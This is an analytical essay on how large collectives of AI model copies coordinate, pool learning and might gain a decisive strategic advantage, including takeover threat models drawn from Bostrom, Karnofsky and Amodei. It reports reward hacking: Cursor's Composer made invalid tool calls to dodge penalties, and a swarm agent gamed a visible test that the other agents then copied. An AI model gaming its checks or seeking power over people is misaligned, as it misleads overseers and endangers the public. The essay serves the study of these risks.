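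Identical weights are also not enough for copies of a model to predict each other. Berdoz and colleagues tested teams of small Qwen3 models, which often failed to agree on a number even though they could communicate. A developer would have to test how well its own copies predict each other before relying on that ability in an emergency.

### The temptation to control everything

In the late 1990s, American military theorists hoped that better communications would let units coordinate themselves. David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein called their idea network-centric warfare. Their 1999 definition, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*, describes connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons to give everyone a shared picture and achieve "a degree of self-synchronization". Units would see what others were doing and adjust without waiting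 for orders.

*The Problem with Network Centric Warfare* objected that self-synchronised forces would sometimes do more harm than good, partly because the armed services have different cultures. It recommended a blend of command styles until the services had better joint training and a common doctrine. Cultural differences should be less of a problem among copies of one model.

Other critics feared that the network would centralise decisions instead. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* argues that officers now make decisions several levels too high because technology makes it so easy to get involved. Archambault (2015), in *Command in War worth another look*, explains the tendency using van Creveld's argument that more information leads to more specialised staffs, which draw information and decisions towards the centre.

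*Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations* reports that micromanagement has been a problem in Ukraine's army. A battalion typically keeps four of its six drone patrols over the front line, where they show its own troops as well as the enemy's. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the country's most senior general, sometimes directs battalion or company commanders himself. Units then wait for instructions, and the headquarters in between lose track of what he wants and struggle to regain control when his attention moves elsewhere. CEPA, an American research institute, also warns that the enemy can locate and destroy the command posts of generals who micromanage.

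Senior officers intervene partly because they are comfortable with small-unit tactics and want to protect their soldiers. An AI centre may have neither motive, but it could still intervene too often because the gain from each intervention is easier to see than the loss. Suppose the centre saves £1,000 by correcting one group's mistake. A thousand other groups learn that the centre may overrule them, so they start checking before they act, and each loses £10 an hour by waiting. The collective then loses £10,000 an hour, even though every group is acting sensibly and wants the project to succeed. The centre can avoid this by announcing in advance which decisions it may overrule.

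Some interventions by higher headquarters are worthwhile. If a company breaks through the enemy's line, it may advance beyond the area in which friendly jamming protects it from drones. Higher headquarters can often see that boundary when the company's own battalion can't. Headquarters can warn the company and still let it decide how to continue. It can also use the forces under its direct control to make up for the company's mistakes, without trying to correct every movement.

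### What an enemy can still do

Jamming, deception and surprise can disrupt groups of machines as well as groups of people. Hill and Niemi expect autonomous weapons to shift control to higher levels of command, because a local officer could not intervene fast enough to improve what a coordinated group of machines was doing. But if the group depends on constant messages, an enemy can break it up by jamming them. Machines that can also act on a stated purpose and predict each other have a way to keep coordinating when messages fail.

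The same predictability can help the enemy. The study of Ukrainian forces notes that Russia's rigid battle drills make its army "predictable and gameable". An enemy that had a copy of a collective's model, and knew roughly what the instances had in their contexts, could run the model on the current situation as often as it liked to see what the collective would probably do.

Suppose ten groups of agents must attack together at one of two river crossings, and the enemy can defend only one. If the groups rely on their shared judgement, they will choose the same crossing, but an enemy with a copy of their model may predict the choice and be waiting there. If each group tosses its own coin, the enemy cannot predict the result, but all ten will choose the same crossing only once in 512 attempts on average. The collective can solve both problems by giving every group the same secret list of random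 numbers in advance. All ten then go to the same crossing, and the enemy can only guess which one, with a 50% chance of being right.

A secret list does not protect copies from a forged report that deceives them all, whereas a group of human officers might include a sceptic. Hill and Niemi point out that differences in judgement are sometimes useful, such as when a force faces an unfamiliar obstacle and needs to try several solutions. A developer could create such differences by giving some copies different instructions or using a second model, but the copies would then predict each other less accurately.

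The enemy might also capture an instance, along with its plans and list of random numbers. The collective can limit the damage by giving each group only what it needs for its own part. But a group that knows less about the overall plan will be worse at inferring what the others are doing when messages stop.

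## How much does pooled experience give back?

Growth also benefits a collective, because a developer can pass what one copy of a model learns to all the others. A million instances can therefore learn from a million times as much experience as one. Patel compares the central AI in *What fully automated firms will look like* to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. He also quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks societies innovate faster when ideas spread freely among many minds.

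### Learning curves in factories and pizza shops

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the average labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If the first aeroplane takes 1,000 hours, the average falls to 800 hours after two aeroplanes and about 107 hours after 1,024. Later researchers found similar learning curves in many industries, some steeper and some flatter.

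Human organisations often fail to share what they learn. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The shops belonged to one chain but had ten different owners. Their unit costs fell as they gained experience, and shops also benefited from the experience of others with the same owner, but not from that of shops with different owners. The know-how also faded quickly.

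Suppose a shop gains 100 units of know-how a week and loses a tenth of its stock each week. The stock stops growing at 1,000 units, when the losses equal the gains. If ten such shops share everything they learn, each gains 1,000 units a week and levels off at 10,000. An AI collective with one owner can share this way, though what it knows about prices, customers or a changing project still goes out of date.

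### Ways to share a lesson

The quickest way to share a lesson is in a written note or a small program, but each instance must find it and spend some of its context on it. Training the lesson into the weights avoids that, and developers can do this in several ways:

- They can collect the records of many instances in one place and retrain a central model on them.
- In federated learning, each device trains its own copy on its own data and sends only the changes in its weights to a server, which averages them. Google developed this for phones, so that it could learn from private data without collecting it.
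- They can merge models that have finished training separately, for instance by averaging their weights. This works best if the models started from the same weights and have not moved far apart.
- They can train one model at several sites that combine their progress only now and then.

Google DeepMind's method for the last of these is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). In conventional training, all the chips combine their results at every step. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for perhaps 30 steps, and the system then averages how far each weight has moved. If a weight starts at 0.50 and four sites end with 0.54, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.50, the average change is +0.03. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.53, but DiLoCo also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds, so the weight may move further.

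In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues cut communication more than a hundredfold this way. Using more copies reduced accuracy, but less so in larger models. With eight copies, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 3.9% higher than in conventional training for a model with 35 million parameters, and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than in conventional training.

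A slow or broken site can still hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) solves this by merging updates as soon as a minimum number of sites has reported. The method waits briefly for the rest only if there is time to spare, and late sites catch up afterwards. The paper compares this to the choice between consistency and availability in the CAP theorem, since the sites keep working but their weights differ slightly. If each chip fails once a year, a system with 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In a simulation of such a system, dividing the chips among 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%.

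Google has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method produced an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Distance therefore does little to stop sites from learning together. But these models learned from ordinary training data, so the results do not show how much a collective gains from its own experience.

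### From one discovery to an updated fleet

Fleet learning means training a shared model on the experience of many deployed copies. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which 96 robots learned to pack phones and their accessories into boxes. The table shows how one robot's discovery, such as a better way to fit the charger, would move through this system. It adds a test before release, whereas the researchers tested their robots only after training.

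| Stage | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The robot sends a record of the whole attempt to the data centre | Data transfer, about 1.58 gigabytes |
| Judging | A human operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure | Checking |
| Selecting | A program finds parts of successful attempts that resemble the moments before recent failures | Computation |
| Training | The shared model learns to imitate successful attempts, with extra practice on the selected parts | Computation |
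| Testing | Two robots that supplied no data make 60 attempts each | Two to three hours' delay |
| Release | All the robots receive the new weights | Delay, while some still use the old ones |

The robots made about 24 attempts a minute, which produced roughly 5 gigabits of data a second. At the same rate per robot, 10,000 robots would produce over 500 gigabits a second and 2,500 attempts a minute for people to judge. If each judgement took ten seconds, more than 400 people would have to be judging at any time. The number of people needed rises in proportion to the fleet, unless a program can judge the attempts.

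The robots also worked at different speeds, and one or more broke down every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted only the affected robots and let the others continue. The researchers calculated that if every update had waited for one attempt from each robot, the fleet would have collected a third as much experience. Stopping the whole fleet for ten minutes after each breakdown would have reduced the total to 74% of what the fleet actually collected.

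Software agents can complete the cycle without moving anything physical. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version before releasing it. Users usually react within an hour, so Cursor doesn't have to pay people to judge the work. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks.

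A developer may also have to choose when to update a model. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) points out that if the same machines train the model and serve its users, merging weights at a busy time can interfere with the service.

### How much came from experience, and how much from better models?

The phone-packing experiment separates the two well, because every fleet started with the same model and each robot collected data for the same length of time. The model succeeded in 79.2% of attempts at the start, 86.7% after training with 16 robots, and 98.3% after training with 96. In 120 test attempts each, the larger fleet's model failed twice and the smaller fleet's failed 16 times.

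The experiment does not show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done just as well. A large fleet at least gathers the experience sooner, and from more varied machines. With only eight robots, training made the model worse than it was at the start, perhaps because the robots had too few successes to cover all the ways they could fail. When the researchers trained on 16 robots' successes without selecting those relevant to recent failures, the success rate fell to 64.2%.

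One model can also learn several tasks from a fleet of robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 robots share a model for eight tasks, including making tea and restocking shelves. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice.

Research on driverless cars provides less evidence about fleets, because much of it uses recordings of human drivers. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and left out all autonomous miles. The models improved steadily as the researchers increased computing, data and model size together, so the improvement cannot be credited to the fleet's own experience.

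A better model can replace a lot of data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained two models at NVIDIA to predict a driver's path. The larger model needed only about 3,000 hours of driving data to perform as well as the smaller one did with 8,192 hours.

Cursor's gains from experience were modest. In comparisons between versions of Composer 1.5, the updated model's changes to code survived 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. It also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. Comparing Composer 1.5 with later versions would be a poor test of learning from use, because Cursor may also have changed the underlying model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the company has relied on models from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

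### Why a million times the data is not a million times better

Error often falls as a power of the amount of data. If error is proportional to data^−0.1, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.1, or about 0.93, which cuts it by about 7%. The table compares this with a much steeper curve.

| Data | Error left if it falls as data^−0.1 | Error left if it falls as data^−0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 93% | 76% |
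| 10 times | 79% | 40% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 times | 25% | 0.4% |

Error can fall quickly as data grows and still level off above zero. In Naumann and colleagues' smaller model, part of the error fell roughly as data^−0.4 and the rest stayed constant. By 8,192 hours of driving, the constant part made up about 93% of the remaining error. They estimate that cutting the remaining error by 1% would take another 4,000 hours, and cutting it by 5% would take 273,000. A million cars could record 273,000 hours in about 16 minutes, but after that even unlimited driving would hardly improve this model, and the developer would need a better one.

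In a simulator, too, adding more recordings of good driving stopped improving the models after 256 hours of data, when the car still left the road about once every kilometre. A small mistake can put a car in a position that good drivers rarely get into, so their recordings do not show how to recover. A fleet's own records include its mistakes, which may be one reason the packing robots improved so quickly. Their failures fell by a factor of eight when the fleet grew sixfold, faster than either column in the table, though the exact figure is uncertain because only two failures were left.

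Large fleets have their clearest advantage in learning from rare events. If a certain kind of accident happens once in a million hours of driving, a car that drives 2,000 hours a year would encounter it once every 500 years on average. A million cars driving at once would encounter it about once an hour. But if 1,000 cars learn the same lesson from these accidents, the fleet learns no more than if one car had learned it and shared it.

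### What can go wrong when every copy learns?

Lessons from different places can conflict. Suppose experience from cars in London would raise a certain weight in the model by 0.2, and experience from cars in New York would lower it by 0.2. Averaging the two changes leaves the weight where it was, so neither lesson is learned. The developer can avoid this by training one model that takes the country into account, or by keeping two models and giving up some of the benefit of pooling.

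New training can also overwrite old skills. Wang and colleagues use a common remedy, which is to mix earlier data with the robots' latest experience. But if each update uses nine old examples for every new one, it takes ten times as much computation as training on the new ones alone.

Updates can come too rarely or too often. The packing robots did best when they received new weights every 500 training steps, with a success rate of 86.7%. The rate was 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps. It was 75.0% with updates every 100 steps, perhaps because the robots gathered too little experience with each version. While an update is spreading, copies with old and new weights may also predict each other less accurately, which matters if they have to act together without messages.

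Some experience is private. In federated learning, the original records stay on each device and only changes to the model's weights are shared, but those changes can still reveal some of what the records contain. Developers can hide each contribution by adding random noise, which largely cancels out when many contributions are averaged. If the noise in each contribution has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 for 100 devices and 0.001 for a million. Protecting privacy this way therefore reduces accuracy less in a large collective than in a small one. Noise does not help if customers forbid any sharing. A company that rents agents to competing firms may have to keep each firm's lessons separate, which splits its pool into a smaller one for each firm.

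Pooled experience spreads bad lessons as easily as good ones. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which its coding model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because that way it received no penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky changes to code. Cursor noticed both habits and corrected the rewards.

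A single software flaw can affect thousands of cars. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise some closed construction zones on freeways. Cars had driven into such zones at least 13 times. Every recalled car had the flaw, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

A correction can reach the whole fleet just as quickly, but it helps only if it works. In November 2025, Waymo finished a software update meant to stop its cars from passing school buses that had stopped for children. A year later the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The update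 may still have helped, because the number of incidents also depends on how long the regulator looked and how far the cars drove. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing each update to a few instances first. Suppose a bad update costs £10 per instance before anyone notices, and a good one is worth 10p per instance per day. Releasing a bad update to a million instances at once costs £10 million, while trying it on 1,000 for a day costs £10,000. Delaying a good update by a day costs about £100,000. The trial is worthwhile if more than about 1% of updates are bad and the trial would reveal the problem. It would probably not reveal a fault that appears once in a million days of use.

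### When is pooling worth its cost?

Pooling needs only one link between each instance and the centre, and training and checking a lesson can take almost the same amount of work no matter how many copies use it.

As with fine-tuning a specialist, the collective must recover the cost of training and checking a lesson before the lesson goes out of date. If that cost is £50,000 and the lesson saves 1p on each of a million tasks a day, recovering it takes five days. If the lesson will be out of date after three, the collective should share it as a note instead.

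The gain in skill must also outweigh any extra coordination that comes with growth. Suppose agents fail 10% of their tasks, error falls as data^−0.1, and a collective grows tenfold. The failure rate falls to 7.9%, so each agent completes about 2.3% more tasks in the same working time. If growth also raises coordination overhead from 10% to 13% of each agent's time, the agent has 3.3% less working time and its output falls slightly. But if each failure destroys as much value as five successes create, the same growth raises the net value of an agent's work by about 26%, even with the added overhead.

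Pooling helps most with work that many instances repeat and someone can check, such as packing phones or repairing software. It helps less with decisions a collective makes only once. If the electric van company enters 50 countries one after another, it can apply lessons from earlier launches to later ones. If it enters all 50 at once to save time, it gains experience from 50 launches, but only after making the decisions that experience could have improved.

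## How much advantage would a million copies have over rivals?

A large collective can attempt more work than a small one, and pooled learning can make each member more skilled. Several writers have argued that an AI collective on the scale of a million copies could prevail over everyone else combined. The strength of this argument depends on how much each extra copy adds and who the rivals are.

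### The argument from numbers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a very large number of minds, none of them superhuman, organised well enough to far outperform any existing person or organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He estimated that the hardware needed to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

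Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes millions of instances, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses, and thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. Together, these writers suggest an argument with five premises:

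1. Whoever trains an AI that can do most skilled work can soon run a million or more copies of it.
2. The copies work many times faster than people and do not need rest.
3. A million copies working together can achieve far more than a few can, including things that no single copy could.
4. No rival or alliance of rivals can match that effort in time.
5. Enough effort in research, hacking, persuasion and business gives power over those who can put in less.

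If all five are true, the collective or its owner could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

A million copies that work 50 times as fast as people, for 168 hours a week instead of 40, put in as much working time as 210 million full-time employees. No company has ever employed a tenth as many people. But diseconomies of scale cast doubt on the claim that a million copies working together achieve far more than a few.

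### Why doesn't twice the research bring twice the progress?

If a robot manufacturer doubles its workers, machines and land, it can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do everything twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that research is different. If two teams invent the same algorithm, the second invention is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

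Trammell argues that a field can absorb only so much effort at any moment, a limit called the parallelisation ceiling. No number of today's engineers could double the robot manufacturer's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the ceiling. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, the engineers could test many changes at once.

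Adding more copies can speed up AI research only so much, for two reasons. Some steps in experiments must wait for earlier ones, as in Amdahl's law, and researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. A developer can't get around this limit by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

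A simplified version of the model needs two equations. If R is the research effort available and P is the ceiling, effective effort is

E = min(R, P)

and if D measures how hard new ideas have become to find, the rate of progress is

g = E/D

Most earlier models assume P has no limit. Once AI does all the AI research, better algorithms let a developer run more researchers on the same hardware, and these researchers improve the algorithms further. If R rises faster than D, progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues on this basis that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

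Trammell's three cases depend on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose that each time the algorithms become twice as good, the developer can run twice as many researchers, but the next doubling is 1.5 times as hard. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year and that the researchers have already reached the ceiling.

| With each doubling, the ceiling rises | Time needed for the next doubling | Time for ten doublings |
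|---|---|---|
| 2 times (case 1) | 25% less than the last | 3.8 years |
| 1.6 times (case 2) | 6% less | 7.6 years |
| 1.5 times (case 3) | The same | 10 years |
| Not at all | 50% more | 113 years |

In case 1, the ceiling keeps up with the number of researchers, so the conventional result holds. In case 2, the ceiling rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than research gets harder, so progress still accelerates, though less. In case 3, the ceiling rises only as fast as research gets harder, and progress continues at a steady rate. The last row, which is not one of Trammell's cases, shows how little a growing population of researchers achieves if nobody improves the tools for dividing their work.

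Other economists have studied a different obstacle, the work that AI cannot yet do. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. These gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that AI cannot do, so the AIs must also become more capable. Neither result rules out Trammell's ceiling, which applies even when AI can do every task.

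Nobody has measured how large a group can get before extra members add little. Trammell expects this limit to be much higher for AIs than for people, because new instances can start with the same weights and context as existing ones and can share code and experiment records. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time to see at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

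Trammell also lists advantages of automation that do not depend on the number of copies. AI researchers may become smarter more quickly than people can, and they will presumably not leave to start a competitor. Developers may one day make them more varied in how they think than people are. At present they think too much alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

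### How many independent opinions do 30 copies have?

In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar effect in AI teams. They ask how many independent agents would provide as much evidence as N agents whose answers are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents, the answer is

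N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 2. The correlation may also change with team size, so Bertalanič and Fortuna set ρ = cN^(−β) and estimate c and β from experiments. If β is zero, the correlation stays the same and the team can never be worth more than 1/c independent agents. If β is between 0 and 1, that number keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to team size.

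In the main experiment, up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions alone and then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's. β was about zero for all three sets of questions. The ceiling was about 1.2 independent agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic word problems. On the word problems, β rose to about 0.25 when the copies did not see each other's answers. The table applies the formula to the word problems, though only the first two rows are within the range the researchers tested.

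| Copies | Independent answers with debate (c = 0.57, β = 0) | Without debate (c = 0.33, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 96 |

Even the last column is too favourable, because it counts different answers, and there are many ways to get a sum wrong. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right, teams had a fixed ceiling whether or not they debated.

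Debate made individual agents more accurate, but most of the gain came from reconsidering the question. Reconsidering without seeing other agents' answers raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate came within three points of the same result. Only mixing different models removed the ceiling; changing how the agents communicated did not.

The same formula applies to the three models whose forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Any number of models with that correlation is equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters. For human forecasters, whose errors have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, the limit is between three and ten.

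These ceilings limit how much copies can add when they all judge the same question, but not when each has different work. If a thousand copies each translate one chapter of a long encyclopedia, it doesn't matter that they would all have translated the first chapter in the same way. Agreement is also harmless when everyone is right. For the strategic argument, the law matters most for decisions that a collective must make as a whole, such as whether to attack a rival.

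### Do more agents bring ability or only speed?

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster. But in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that they add little ability to solve harder problems, and that the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that millions or even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

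Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of token use, the exponent would be about 0.1. But this is weak evidence about teams, because experiments also need hardware, and the researchers may have used the extra tokens for other work.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the same conclusion. It treats insight as a serial process, so faster instances produce it sooner but more instances do not. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of a person's serial thinking in less than four days. If this is right, a small collective on fast chips could beat a much larger one on slow chips.

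OpenAI's October results also fit Naam's view, since most came from single agents and their difficulty had more to do with the model than with the number of agents. The Navier–Stokes proof does not settle the matter, because OpenAI published no attempt by a smaller team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used 1,000 agents to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This shows that a team of that size can finish a very large job. But dozens of agents had already written such a proof in September, so the result is little evidence of whether the extra agents could solve anything harder.

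The best evidence against Naam is *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). Its agents had no assigned roles and shared their findings in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team succeeded as often as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could. In another test, four agents had to produce the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Theirs was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best single agent's.

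Park and colleagues tested teams of at most a few dozen agents, which solved no more than 8% of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks. Agents working separately could do better when computing was limited or there was no clear measure of progress. So adding agents can make a group more capable, at least where the agents can tell a good partial result from a bad one and pass it on.

Naam compares experiments with about 100 agents to the assumptions in models of AI progress, then extrapolates both to a billion agents, far beyond the range of the experiments. The table shows three curves that start the same way. One unit is the gain from using ten agents instead of one.

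| Agents | Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | Each adds the same | Each adds 26% more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 9 | 27 |

At 100 agents, the last two curves differ by 13%, which a test with a few dozen tasks could easily miss. At a billion agents, they differ threefold. Small tests can also miss the benefit of having more agents on problems that each agent has only a tiny chance of solving.

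Naam acknowledges that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, is not sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

### How large is a lead over someone with the same problem?

An inefficient collective can still beat an even less efficient rival. The table shows how much more useful effort a larger collective has than an equally well-organised smaller one.

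| Copies compared with the rival | Useful effort grows in proportion to copies | Grows with their square root | Grows with their 0.1 power | Both have passed the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 2 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 32 | 2 | 1 |

If both collectives have passed the ceiling in some field, the larger one gains nothing there from its extra copies. Better organisation could then matter more than hardware, because a collective that doubles its ceiling also doubles its effective effort.

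#### A lone leader

Suppose one developer has a million copies and nobody else has comparable AI. Its rivals would be companies, governments and alliances of people, which also suffer from control loss, slow reports and conflicting interests. Even if the collective wasted 99% of its effort, it would do the work of 2.1 million full-time employees. The ceiling in any one field would matter less because the collective could work in many fields at once. Amodei mentions software, cyber operations, physical technology, relationship building and statecraft.

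Human institutions are also slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of the US Congress, which can take several years to act. If a government needs a week to approve a response, an opponent that thinks 50 times as fast has the equivalent of almost a year to prepare for it.

But human institutions are much more capable than any single person. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of human collectives. On this view, a million AI copies would compete with older collective intelligences that already control armies, power stations and chip factories. Amodei replies that the AIs could take over existing robots or design new ones, and that people often act on behalf of someone they have never met.

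A lone leader's advantage also depends on how long its lead lasts. In six months, an instance running at 50 times human speed can do 25 years of human thinking. Meanwhile, an opponent that takes two weeks to answer each move makes only 13 moves, and a factory that takes two years to build is a quarter finished. The leader could do a great deal in that time through hacking, persuasion or trading, but much less through any plan that needs new factories.

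#### Several equal collectives

In an interview with Amodei, Patel asked why China and America could not both have a country of geniuses in a data centre. If rival collectives are about the same size, none has an advantage in numbers, and the outcome depends on who is ahead and whether the lead grows.

The value of a head start depends heavily on which of Trammell's cases holds. Suppose two developers follow the same research path and one is six months ahead. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings in the earlier example, its algorithms will be about 17 times as good as its rival's in case 1, where the ceiling keeps up with the number of researchers. They will be 1.9 times as good in case 2 and only 1.4 times as good in case 3. A low ceiling therefore reduces the advantage of being ahead as well as the advantage of being larger.

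A decisive strategic advantage also requires the leader to prevail over its rivals combined. If the leader has 50 units of effort and two rivals with 30 each form an alliance, the alliance can exceed the leader's effort only if it loses less than a sixth of its own to poor coordination. That may be difficult because the allies do not share a goal, so each has reasons to hide its best methods and leave the most demanding work to the other. If they use different models, they also cannot simply exchange weights or internal states. A collective of copies that share a goal avoids many of these problems, which gives it an advantage over an alliance of the same total size.

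Naam thinks a world with many competing AIs is safer and more likely to last than one with a single dominant AI. He argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that frontier intelligence has no natural monopoly. If he is right, each leader should expect rivals, though it could still have none for a short period that is long enough to matter.

#### Many people with AI assistants

The first AI that can match a human genius will probably appear in a world that already uses many weaker AIs. A commenter on the forum post *The first super-intelligent AGI will be built by a team* expects everyone on Earth to have thousands of AI helpers by then, leaving the owner of the genius-level AI "outnumbered 70 trillion to one". Existing hardware couldn't run that many, but even if only 100 million people had ten instances each, those instances would outnumber a collective of a million copies by 1,000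 to one.

Most of those instances will be writing emails and repairing software. If one in 1,000 is working on defence against the collective, the two sides have equal numbers, but the defenders belong to thousands of organisations with different aims. They also have to protect every hospital and power station, while the collective can attack whichever is weakest. The evidence on teams also shows that having more helpers cannot always make up for their lower ability.

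The defenders have some advantages too. They already have most of the local knowledge that the collective would have to gather, and many of them can act without waiting for a common plan. People's errors are also less correlated than AI models' errors, so a trick that deceives every copy of one model may not deceive every defender. The defenders would lose some of this protection if they all took advice from the same model. If the collective's owner also owned that model, they could lose their AI assistants too.

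### Can a large collective stay in touch with reality?

Sceptics expect a very large collective to become slow to change its mind and to mistake good scores on its own measures for success. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, think societies of agents may have abilities beyond those of any one model. Other researchers have made a similar claim, and Holme (2026) replies in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence.

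Experiments have already found some coordination costs in teams of AI agents. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave four agents a decision to make. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, teams of most models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Teams of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

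*Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) tested 32 coding agents on a hard optimisation problem and changed only which agents could see each other's attempts and scores. When everyone saw everything, the agents copied the best program in view. More than half were soon working on versions of one program, even though it was only slightly ahead. This happened about twice as fast as when each agent saw only a few others. Then one agent found a way to score well on the test it could see without really improving its program. Nearly all the others copied the method, and over 90% of the swarm's late gains disappeared on a separate test.

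The swarm's members were honest, shared a goal and had perfect access to one another's work, but they still lost track of what the score was supposed to measure. A larger collective could make a bigger version of the same mistake, which is why Gwern Branwen wants a slow outer measure, such as bankruptcy, to correct fast internal ones.

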